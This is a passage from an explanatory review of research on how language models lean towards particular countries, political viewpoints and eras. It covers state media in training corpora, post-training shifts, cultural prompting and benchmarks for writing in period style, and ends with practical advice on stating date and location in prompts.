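Earlier work on geographic skew mostly compared models' opinions with those of people in different countries. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from international surveys. According to Wang and Suresh's summary, models' default answers were closest to opinion in the United States and parts of Western Europe. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a map of 107 countries, based on ten survey questions about subjects such as religion, trust and national pride. The models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map.

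*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), the most recent replication, tested 12 models, including several from China. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all landed in the half where people put self-expression above economic and physical security. GPT-4o was close to the average position that Tao and colleagues had found.

The exact positions are much less reliable. A change in the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as the distance between some countries. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated

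noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

The noise was larger than the differences between models in 42% of cases, which makes it risky to rank models by how Western they are. This is a weaker objection to the overall Western lean, because the noise would also be large relative to the differences if every model had the same Western values. Even so, a model that shares the values of Sweden or the United States won't necessarily apply American tax rules.

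### Is an American answer a sensible guess?

When a model knows nothing about the user, it might be reasonable to guess the most likely country. More ChatGPT users live in the United States than in any other country, so an answer that assumes the user lives there could reflect that guess rather than a skew in the training text.

Americans are a minority of ChatGPT's users overall, but they may be a majority of those who write in English. Airefs, a marketing blog, puts the United States at 18.0% of ChatGPT's visitors in October 2026, followed by India at 10.4%, with Canada at 3.6%. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* gives India a slightly larger share, with 100 million of about 800 million weekly users. If everyone in these three countries wrote in English, Americans would make up 18.0 ÷ 32.0, or 56%, of their English-speaking users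 by the Airefs figures. Including Britain, Australia, Nigeria and everyone who writes in English as a second language would lower that share, while excluding the many Indians who write in other languages would raise it.

The United States is therefore probably the best single guess for a question in English, though it may be wrong about half the time. So in the English results, part of the 24% that Wang and Suresh found, and of the 9% in *WildSEEK*, could come from a reasonable guess. The regional results in LocQA could be partly explained the same way, since someone who writes in Spanish is more likely to live in Mexico than in Honduras.

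The objection is much weaker for the main LocQA result, which excludes English. Few people who ask for an emergency number in Korean, Hebrew or Japanese are in the United States, so a model guessing sensibly would hardly ever give only the American answer. Spanish is the main exception, because tens of millions of Spanish speakers live in the United States, and LocQA counts the country among its 20 Spanish-speaking locales. Guessing also can't explain why a model adds the American phone code after giving the correct Korean one.

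A model that makes a good guess about the user's country can also state that guess. Suppose 56% of the people who ask about unemployment insurance in English are American. A reply that gives the American rules without saying so misleads the other 44%, whereas beginning with "In the United States" adds only four words and warns them. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the location or state which country an answer covers. Some assistants may already know roughly where a user is from account settings or an internet address. The tests did not supply this information, so they may overstate how often users of those products get an answer for the wrong country.

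## Do political judgements come from the region of the text or from later training?

Post-training made models mention the United States more often. The origin of their political leanings is more disputed, and two studies from May 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that governments already influence models through the text they put online. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) concludes that models' preferences for some countries over others come from post-training.

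### From state media to model answers

Waight and colleagues ran six studies, five of them about China. They first searched for Chinese state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared its documents with 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political ideas. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. Two human checkers judged that 86% and 95% of the pairs just above the threshold involved copying.

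About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX and roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the official wording had spread to other sites. Counting pages by web address would miss these copies. This may explain why *The World as Viewed by 136Countries*, which counted by address, found that state outlets supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2.

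To find out whether commercial models had been trained on such text too, Waight and colleagues tested whether five OpenAI and Anthropic models could complete phrases typical of state-coordinated media. Given the first ten words of a 20-word phrase, the models reproduced the rest almost exactly in 3% to nearly 10% of cases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. In a sample of CulturaX, the official openings had more varied continuations than the ordinary ones, so the models probably weren't just guessing set phrases and had probably been trained on such text. The test doesn't measure how much of it they were trained on, because the researchers chose the phrases that a model would be most likely to memorise.

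#### The pretraining experiment

Only one of the six studies changed what a model learned from. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, in a version with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on three different sets of documents:

- news articles scripted by the government
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
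- general Chinese web text from CulturaX, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media

Every copy then received the same post-training on English instructions. The researchers asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a copy that had skipped the extra pretraining:

win rate = questions with a more favourable answer ÷ all questions

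The win rate was almost 80% after extra pretraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, where 50% would mean no overall change. The other two sets raised it by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the copy without extra pretraining answered yes, as did the copy trained on 64,000 general web documents. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country".

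The difference between the three sets is good causal evidence, because the copies differed only in their extra text. The size of the effect in a commercial model is less clear. The new documents came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence, and a win rate measures how often answers become more favourable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1.

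The effect was strongest in Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese. Answers in English also changed, but less.

#### Commercial models

This suggested a test for models that outsiders can't retrain. If state media influenced a commercial model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, but only 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

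With an AI judge, the share for questions about China was 69% for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, in versions from early 2024. The larger model from each company showed the larger difference. The result also held for real questions that mentioned Xi or the Chinese Communist Party, 822 from ChatGPT users and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The language of the prompt clearly changed the answers in these tests, because nothing else differed, but the tests don't establish why. Chinese writers with no ties to the government may also describe their country more favourably than English writers do, and developers may have used different examples or raters for post-training in Chinese.

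#### Thirty-seven other countries

The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. China was not among them. Four models answered about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' answers in its own language tended to be about its government, leaders and institutions.

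This study is correlational. Countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, differ from Sweden and Estonia in many other ways, including wealth and the amount of text online. Waight and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The pattern generally disappeared when they asked about China or the United States in the same languages, so it doesn't come from some languages having a warmer tone overall. The pattern held when they used Spanish instead of English for comparison, and for three of the four models when they used Chinese.

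All the main results come from older models. Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the analysis of the 37 countries with newer models, and published the results on the project's website.

### Whose state media do the corpora contain?

If state media explain the results for the 37 countries, the corpora should contain a lot of state media in those countries' languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that the share of pages from state outlets in FineWeb-2 varies widely by language. It is 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. But it is also 7.7% in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, where all of those pages come from a broadcaster with editorial independence. The share of state media is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the government controls the outlets. A more precise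 version of the 37-country study would replace press freedom with the share of each language's text that comes from controlled outlets.

State media of all kinds made up only 0.2–0.6% of the English pages in any FineWeb crawl. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of those pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their page count more than doubled in 2016. In late 2024 the number of pages from independent public broadcasters fell sharply, probably because publishers began to block crawlers. The 39% and 93% figures use each outlet's 2025 classification for every year. With the 2022 classifications, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

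Some governments also publish far more in English than others. The research behind the dataset compared government-controlled outlets and found 215,984 English articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. On most topics related to Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the factual statements. They wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, whereas Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. Models are also trained on private newspapers and encyclopaedias, so they won't necessarily adopt the Russian wording, but the Ukrainian government's own account would reach them mostly through other publishers.

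State media can also influence answers without any training. In another experiment, models received state media articles as reference material for questions about disputed territories. Their agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 combinations of model and source and rose in 2. When the reference material came from Wikipedia, agreement rose in 7 of 8 cases.

### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent compared the base and post-trained versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One came from France (Mistral), two from the United States (Llama 3 and Gemma 4) and four from China (Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4). Bladon and Bent wrote short accounts of invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft in its airspace, and filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries. Each model had to say which country acted more justifiably and,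 separately, which acted less justifiably. The prompts were in English, French or Chinese.

Each country played both roles, and the researchers averaged over both orders of the names, so a preference for the first option would cancel out. They kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models usually gave opposite answers to the two questions, as they should if they have a real preference.

They measured preferences in log-odds. For a choice between China and another country,

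log-odds = log P(China) − log P(other country)

odds = e^(log-odds)

where log is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. A score of 0 means even odds. A score of +1 means that the model gives China 2.7 times the probability of the other country, and −1 means the reverse. The table shows the average English scores for the four Chinese models:

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Odds for China, base | Odds for China, post-trained |
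|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | 0.86 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | 0.78 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.23 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.63 to 1 | 0.49 to 1 |

Qwen's base model had no clear preference, even though its developer, Alibaba, is Chinese. After later training, its score rose by 3.06, which is about a 21-fold increase in the odds (e^3.06). Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift, but the final odds were 18 to 1. If Chinese pretraining text were enough to produce a pro-China verdict on this test, the base model should have shown one.

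#### How general is the result?

Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China after post-training, and all three Western models moved away from it, by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent therefore count six of seven families as moving in the direction of the developer's country or region. If each family were equally likely to move either way, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be

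p = 2 × (7 + 1) ÷ 2^7 = 0.125

If each family were equally likely to shift in either direction, at least six of the seven would shift the same way by chance one time in eight (16 of 128 possible outcomes). A test that also takes the size of each shift into account gives p = 0.032, but seven families are still few.

GLM's base model is also unusual because it had much stronger preferences between countries than the other base models, and post-training weakened those preferences. Bladon and Bent suspect that its developer had already trained it on some instruction-style data. Leaving GLM out gives five of six families and a p-value of 0.22.

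A Western model can move away from China without moving towards its developer's own country. Mistral's developer is based in France, but the post-trained model scored −1.46 on favouring France when prompted in English, or odds of about 0.23 to 1. It favoured France only when prompted in French, with a score of +0.45, or odds of 1.6 to 1.

Forcing a model to choose between two answers may hide or exaggerate its preferences. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 0.04%, so its score is almost no evidence of what it would normally write. When Bladon and Bent let the post-trained models explain their reasoning before choosing, Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1, and its final choices were split almost evenly. The study's most striking number, +2.91, therefore describes an immediate answer, and users who ask for an explanation might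 see a much weaker preference.

Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their base models may hold leanings that the test does not elicit. They also can't tell which part of post-training caused the shifts, or whether any developer intended them. A company might accidentally change its model's views of countries while training it to be helpful or to avoid offence.

### Does the developer's country predict the answers?

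Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) provided earlier evidence on developers in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. In a new conversation, the same model rated how positively its description presented the person, on a five-point scale. This method avoids asking models for their opinions directly, but two models' scores could differ because of how they rate descriptions as well as what they write.

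Both the prompt language and the developer's region affected how models rated political figures. Models from Western developers gave relatively high ratings to figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. Buyl and colleagues found the largest gaps between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The American models were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

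Buyl and colleagues didn't test base models, so the effect of the developer's region could come from pretraining text, post-training or both. The developer's country doesn't fully determine a model's politics, since American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values.

Waight and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o when both were prompted in the same language. They judged DeepSeek's answers more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts, in both English and Chinese. Differences in the two companies' pretraining text or post-training could explain that gap, but prompt language can't.

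Other results don't follow the developer's nationality. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, the models received a neutral description and two opposing national accounts, without being told which country each account came from. A model could choose either account, call both equally correct or reject both. The table covers the 14 events between the United States and China. Its last column shows the effect of telling the model to be unbiased and not to rely on stereotypes.

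| Model (developer's country) | American account | Chinese account | Both or neither | American account, told to be unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 83% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 14% | 14% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 21% | 48% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29% | 24% | 48% | 24% |

The Russian model chose the American account about five times as often as the Chinese account, and even the Chinese model chose the American account slightly more often. The Chinese model is a Qwen model from the same family as the one Bladon and Bent tested, but larger, so the strong pro-China preference they measured may depend on the size of the model or the kind of question. The choices don't measure favouritism alone, because one side's account of an event may be more accurate.

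Telling the models to be unbiased hardly helped. Each percentage comes from 42 answers, so GPT-4o-mini's change from 81% to 83% is a difference of one answer. Naming the country behind each account had a much larger effect on GigaChat. Its choice of the American account fell from 71% to 14%, and its choice of "equally correct" rose from 14% to 62%. Perhaps post-training had made it less likely to side openly with a named country, but Salnikov and colleagues didn't test this.

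A similar instruction worked better on the smaller Qwen model. When Bladon and Bent told it to answer as neutrally as possible, its score on the "more justifiably" question fell from +3.09 to +1.37. The odds fell substantially, from 22:1 to about 4:1, but were still far from neutral.

### How both explanations can be right

The two main studies changed different stages of training. Waight and colleagues varied the pretraining text and kept post-training the same, while Bladon and Bent compared models with the same pretraining before and after post-training. An effect at one stage doesn't rule out an effect at the other.

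The two studies also asked models different kinds of questions. Waight and colleagues asked mostly about leaders, institutions and political systems, which are among the most tightly controlled subjects in Chinese media. Bladon and Bent asked for verdicts on invented incidents and left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong. Official text could easily affect what a model writes about Xi Jinping without affecting its verdict on an invented aerial clash.

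Bladon and Bent's own figures partly support the text explanation. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If the shifts were random, the probability of all seven going the same way would be 2 ÷ 128, or about 0.016. The average shift of 0.32 raises the odds by only 38%, and part of it could come from the translations, which an AI model wrote in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. But the shift appeared before post-training and was not reliably larger in the post-trained models. The language difference that Waight and colleagues found in commercial models could therefore begin in pretraining.

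A base model can also look neutral because it has learned several opposing viewpoints. The mixture equation applies here, with viewpoints in place of eras:

P(favours China) = sum over viewpoints of P(viewpoint | prompt) × P(favours China | viewpoint)

Suppose a model has learned two styles of writing about disputes. Text in the first style favours China 90% of the time, and text in the second does so 10% of the time. If the base model uses the two styles equally often, it favours China in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of cases, a log-odds score of 0. If post-training raises the first style's share to 90%, the model favours China in 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of cases, a score of about +1.5. The preference appears only after post-training, although the model learned both styles from the pretraining text.

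Two findings fit this account. Bladon and Bent repeated their test with invented countries and found that the post-trained Qwen favoured Zhaodong, whose name sounds Chinese, and disfavoured Bretherland, whose name sounds English. Post-training is unlikely to have included examples about either place, so the model probably drew on associations between names and countries learned in pretraining. When Salnikov and colleagues told all four of their models to answer as a Chinese patriot, the share of answers choosing the Chinese account rose to between 93% and 100%. Even the models that rarely chose the Chinese account by default could evidently answer from that viewpoint.

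Post-training could teach a new preference directly instead of only selecting among existing viewpoints, and neither finding rules that out. One way to check would be to give Qwen's base model the incidents in the style of a Chinese news agency and then in the style of an American one. If its verdicts changed sharply, the model would already have learned both leanings before post-training. If they stayed near even, post-training would more likely have created the preference.

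Waight and colleagues have some direct evidence that the two stages interact. When they translated the post-training instructions into Chinese without changing their content, pretraining on scripted news had a smaller effect. A model that receives a lot of post-training in Chinese may therefore show less influence from state media than the main Llama experiment suggests. A full test would combine at least two sets of pretraining text with two kinds of post-training, say one by a Chinese developer and one by an American, and put both sets of questions to every resulting model.

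### Region but not period

None of these studies varies the period of political text while keeping its region fixed. Waight and colleagues matched scripted articles with other news from the same years, which keeps the period from distorting their comparison but also means they can't measure its effect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tracks state media from 2013 to 2025 but doesn't train models on different years. Salnikov and colleagues' test covers events as far back as the 18th century, but uses modern accounts of those events. The closest experiment, BookPAGE, tuned models on novels from different decades, but it concerns social roles, not governments or disputes between countries.

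The evidence that political judgements depend on the region of the training text is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they depend on its era. The scripted articles could help provide evidence about era because they come from one country and cover 11 years. Researchers could continue pretraining one copy of a model on articles from 2012 to 2014 and another on articles from 2020 to 2022, with the two sets matched by newspaper, topic and length, and then ask both copies the same undated questions about China.

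## Can a prompt move a model to another time or place?

Most people who use a model can't retrain it, but they can specify the date, the country or whose opinion they want in a prompt. In the mixture equation, this mainly changes the weight given to each era, country or viewpoint. The model's information about each one still comes from its training. Adding "in Kenya" to a tax question may be enough to get Kenya's rules if the model has learned them, but otherwise the model may produce a confident guess.

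| What the user adds | What it can change | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Which period's facts and vocabulary the model uses | Events the training text didn't cover |
| A country | Whose laws, prices and customs the model assumes | Local facts missing from the training text |
| A persona | Whose opinions and style the model imitates | What a particular person thinks |
| Another language | Which language's text the answer resembles | The country, if several share the language |
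| Current local documents | The facts available to the model | Anything the documents omit or get wrong |

Documents are the only item in the table that can fill a gap in knowledge. For example, GPT-3.5's estimates of British inflation rose to about the right level once the prompt included recent prices. Language is one of the vaguest clues to place. Mor-Lan and colleagues point out that French is an official language in 29 countries.

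### Asking a model to ignore the future

To test a model's forecasts on past events, a researcher might tell it to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2018. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. The instructions worked for about 82.5% of direct questions about facts, such as who the American president is, and for 70% of questions about words whose meaning has changed.

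The success rate fell to 19.2% when a later event affected the answer but the question didn't mention it. For example, with a cutoff of 2018, the right year for the Tokyo Olympics was 2020, as then planned, because the COVID-19 pandemic had not yet delayed the Games to 2021.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did much better on these indirect questions. With the same instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72% and GPT-4o on 14%. But asking an ordinary model to reason can make it do worse. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a filtered set of the indirect questions and stricter scoring. GPT-4o initially scored 51%. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered this to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. GPT-4o reached 66% when it restated its cutoff in one sentence and then recalled relevant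 facts with their dates.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The model had already dated all of them correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain its failures. It gave the required "no" 72% of the time after a plain instruction and 89.5% after the two recall steps. The higher figure may overstate how well the method works, since a model that always answered "no" would score 100%.

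These prompts are useful for exercises in historical imagination but a poor way to test forecasts, because a single memorized outcome can spoil the result. A time-restricted model is safer for that purpose if little later text has leaked into its training data.

### Writing as if it were 1914

Imitating a period also requires matching its style and assumptions. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. They then used a separate model to estimate when each continuation was written.

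The estimated dates for GPT-4o's text peaked in the 21st century, and giving it 20 sample passages instead of one didn't help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, produced text whose estimated dates closely matched those of the real books. So did GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning on about 2,000 period passages.

People were harder to fool in another test, where expert readers had to pick which of four answers to a question came from a real period source. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini 30%, GPT-4o 10% and the ordinary GPT-4o-mini 4%. Random guessing would have given each about 25%. Some models' answers also included remarks about what was "not yet known" in 1914, which showed that they were not written then. These remarks appeared in as many as 20% of a model's answers.

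Newer models are much better at this. The Chronologic benchmark, which Underwood and colleagues released in September 2026, has 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each comes with a description of its setting, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897 or a religious periodical from New York in 1903. The model may have to restore a missing sentence, write a passage or a line of dialogue, solve a textbook problem or supply a fact. Some questions test whether it admits that nobody could have known the answer at the time. One is about the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna from the viewpoint of 1924, before the device existed.

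There are two ways to score the answers. Likelihood scoring measures how probable a model finds the real historical answer compared with several wrong or anachronistic ones. The alternative is to let the model write its own answer and have another model judge it against the historical one. The two methods produce very different rankings:

| Model | Scoring | Missing text | New passages | Knowledge and inference |
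|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | Likelihood | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's modern twin, base | Likelihood | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Likelihood | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Talkie-1930, post-trained | Written answer | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | Written answer | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written answer | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

All scores are out of 100, but a likelihood score can't be compared directly with a score for written answers.

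#### Why style affects the likelihood score

An 1888 medical textbook says of blood circulation, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A modern model's version calls the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver", a phrase that was rare before 1960. Likelihood scoring, like perplexity, averages over all the tokens in an answer, so the score depends on style as well as facts. If a modern model assigns a typical probability of 5% to the tokens of a correct Victorian answer and 10% to those of a wrong answer in modern English, it will choose the wrong answer, even if it could have stated the correct fact in its own words.

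Talkie's lead is smallest on knowledge questions, probably because a short answer such as "Duke of Anjou" leaves little room for style. In a long passage, a few words state the facts and most of the others reflect the style. As further evidence, fine-tuning a small Qwen model on period text raised its score for missing text from 8.6 to 36.2 but slightly lowered its knowledge score, from 37.0 to 34.4.

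Likelihood is the more relevant measure of inherited priors, because it shows how probable a text is under the model as well as whether the model can produce it. But Talkie's lead comes partly from predicting the style of old prose better, so it isn't clear evidence that the model has inherited the period's beliefs. The written answers show that a leading modern model can usually produce at least one suitable reply when given a date and a setting.

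To see how much the description of the setting matters, Underwood's team gave GPT-5.4 questions paired with the wrong descriptions. Its score for new passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its scores for missing text and knowledge fell by 6 and 7 points. The descriptions evidently help, and the test may understate how much, because the wrong ones came from the same benchmark and so still pointed to the same hundred years.

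The newest models can also match the style of a particular decade. GPT-4o's answers read as about 79 years too modern on average, according to the benchmark's dating tool, while GPT-6 Astra's read as only 4 years too modern. The newest models still tend to caricature. In their 19th-century fiction, characters say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women are exaggeratedly pious.

### Naming the country

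The best-known method for place is cultural prompting, which tells a model to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), which was later extended to newer models, tested it for the 107 countries and territories on its map of survey values. With cultural prompting, GPT-4o's average distance from a country's real position on the map fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its answers moved closer for 71% of countries. The distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance for Finland, which GPT-4o nearly matched by default, rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

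Naming a country can also move a model's answers towards those of another country. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a different survey about cultural values. Naming a country in the prompt moved seven models' answers closer overall to those of the six countries named, and moved Llama 3.1's further away. When told to answer for France, all eight answered more like Americans than like the French.

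The wording of the request matters too. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, in seven languages and for 13 countries. They compared four prompts: the translated question alone, "I am from" the country, an instruction to answer as if from the country, and a request to predict how someone from there would answer. For each prompt they calculated

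improvement = distance from local opinion before − distance after

where "before" is the model's answer in English with no country named. Distances run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | Answer as if from there | Predict a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
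| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, while changing only the language had almost no effect or made the match worse. The best result for GPT-5.4 cut the distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. No prompt could have brought it to zero, because the study compares a single answer from the model with the whole spread of answers in a country, and one answer can't match a population that disagrees.

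The models adjusted best on religion, where differences between countries are large and well known. They did worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated trust in India and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. Gains were also small for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the default answers needed only slight changes.

The language of a prompt can also have opposite effects in different models. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), Claude moved further towards collectivist values when the prompt was in the user's own language, while Gemini seemed to link local languages with more individual freedom. Stating the country is therefore better than relying on a model to infer it from the language.

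Some failures probably happen because the model has the relevant knowledge but the prompt doesn't bring it out. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal states directly, a technique called steering. This produced more distinctive local content than naming the country in the prompt. For Egypt and Israel, steering worked better when the prompt also named the country.

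### When the location shouldn't matter

An assistant that always receives the user's location may use it in answers that have nothing to do with place. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", and paired each with 193 countries. They put the country in a user profile before the request, in the system prompt, or in both, and counted the answers that referred to it:

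| Model | User profile | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

Qwen compared time to a tide in Kiribati when responding to a user there. Gemini set a chase in Sydney when asked for the plot of an action film for an Australian user.

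When no location was given, the rate was at most 0.04%, so Col and Chan describe Llama's 31.7% as a 793-fold increase. The multiple is less informative than the percentage, because the low baseline doesn't mean that the models' default answers mentioned no places. A default story set in New York would count as a reference only when the assigned country was the United States, one case in 193.

The system prompt also included the instruction to "avoid being generic", which could have encouraged local detail. The user profile contained no such instruction, so this can't explain the results there. The count includes harmless references, such as a chase through Sydney that an Australian may well enjoy. It is also based mostly on place names, so it misses subtler changes in tone or assumptions.

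Even an empty profile had some effect. When the location was "Unknown", Llama's rate was between 0.5% and 2.9%, and some models treated the word as a place name, as in "the kingdom of Unknown".

### Stereotypes

A model that adapts to a group can overlook how individuals within it differ. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models details about 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, such as their age, education, occupation and region. The models then predicted each person's answers to 55 questions. These details brought the predictions closer to the person's real answers for five of the seven models. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation between predicted and real answers rose from 0.584 to 0.613.

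They also counted how often a model's predictions of a person's answers were closer to the typical answers of that person's group than the person's own answers were. Suppose a group's typical answer to a question is 5 out of 10, one member answers 9, and the model predicts 6. The prediction is one point from the typical answer and the member's own answer is four points away, so the model has pulled that person towards the group. Across all the questions, this happened for 80.8% of people with GPT-5.1. When people are compared with other members of their group instead of with the model's predictions, the figure is about 50%.

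Part of this is unavoidable, because anyone who knew only a stranger's age, job and region would do best to guess near the middle of that group. The guess becomes a stereotype when an assistant treats it as a fact about the user.

Replacing the profile with a conversation about careers or investments lowered GPT-5.1's rate to 32.4%. But the correlation between its answers and people's real answers also fell, to between 0.54 and 0.57, which was lower than with no information about them. Its answers had moved away from the group's without getting closer to the individual's, so an assistant would do better to ask a particular user what they think.

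### What to do in practice

Users should state the date and the country whenever the answer depends on them, and say how the model should use them. "Which tax rules apply in Kenya in 2026?" is clearer than "I'm from Kenya". Asking the model to predict what people in a place think usually works better than asking it to play a local person, though a real survey is better still.

For recent or local facts, the prompt should include the data, from a source the user has reason to trust, because a date alone doesn't give the model that information. Several models can also repeat the date in their prompt while using the past tense for later years, so the right date in a reply doesn't prove that the rest of the answer is up to date.

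Developers who automatically add a user's location to the prompt could include it only when a request needs it, or tell the model when to ignore it. Col and Chan didn't test either remedy, but their results give good reason to try both.

A simple check is to change the date or country in the prompt and compare the answers. The end of the tax year should change from 5 April for Britain to 30 June for Australia, while instructions for sorting a list in Python should stay the same. Including a few questions with known answers also helps, because a model can change its answer when the country changes and still be wrong, as the results for France show.

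Researchers who use a model to label thousands of historical documents need a stricter check. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, had GPT-5.5 identify emotions in 200 paragraphs from 17th-century English books. It agreed with their labels 94% of the time, but most paragraphs lack any given emotion, so "no" is usually correct. It scored only 0.69 out of 1 on a measure that gives more weight to finding the emotions that are present.

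They recommend having experts label a random sample and using it to correct the model's results. For an average, the correction is

corrected average = average of the model's labels − average error in the expert sample

Suppose a model rates the optimism of 10,000 newspaper articles from 1900 at 6.0 out of 10 on average. A historian rates 200 of them, chosen at random, and finds that the model's ratings are 0.8 points too high on average, so the corrected average is 5.2. The sample has to be random because the model's errors on the articles that are easiest to read may be quite different from its errors on the rest.

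## Can changing the training data or its labels correct the skew?

Users who rely on prompts to correct the skew have to state the date and country every time. Developers could instead change what the model learns from, by altering how much text comes from each period or country, attaching a date or source to every document, or training a finished model further.

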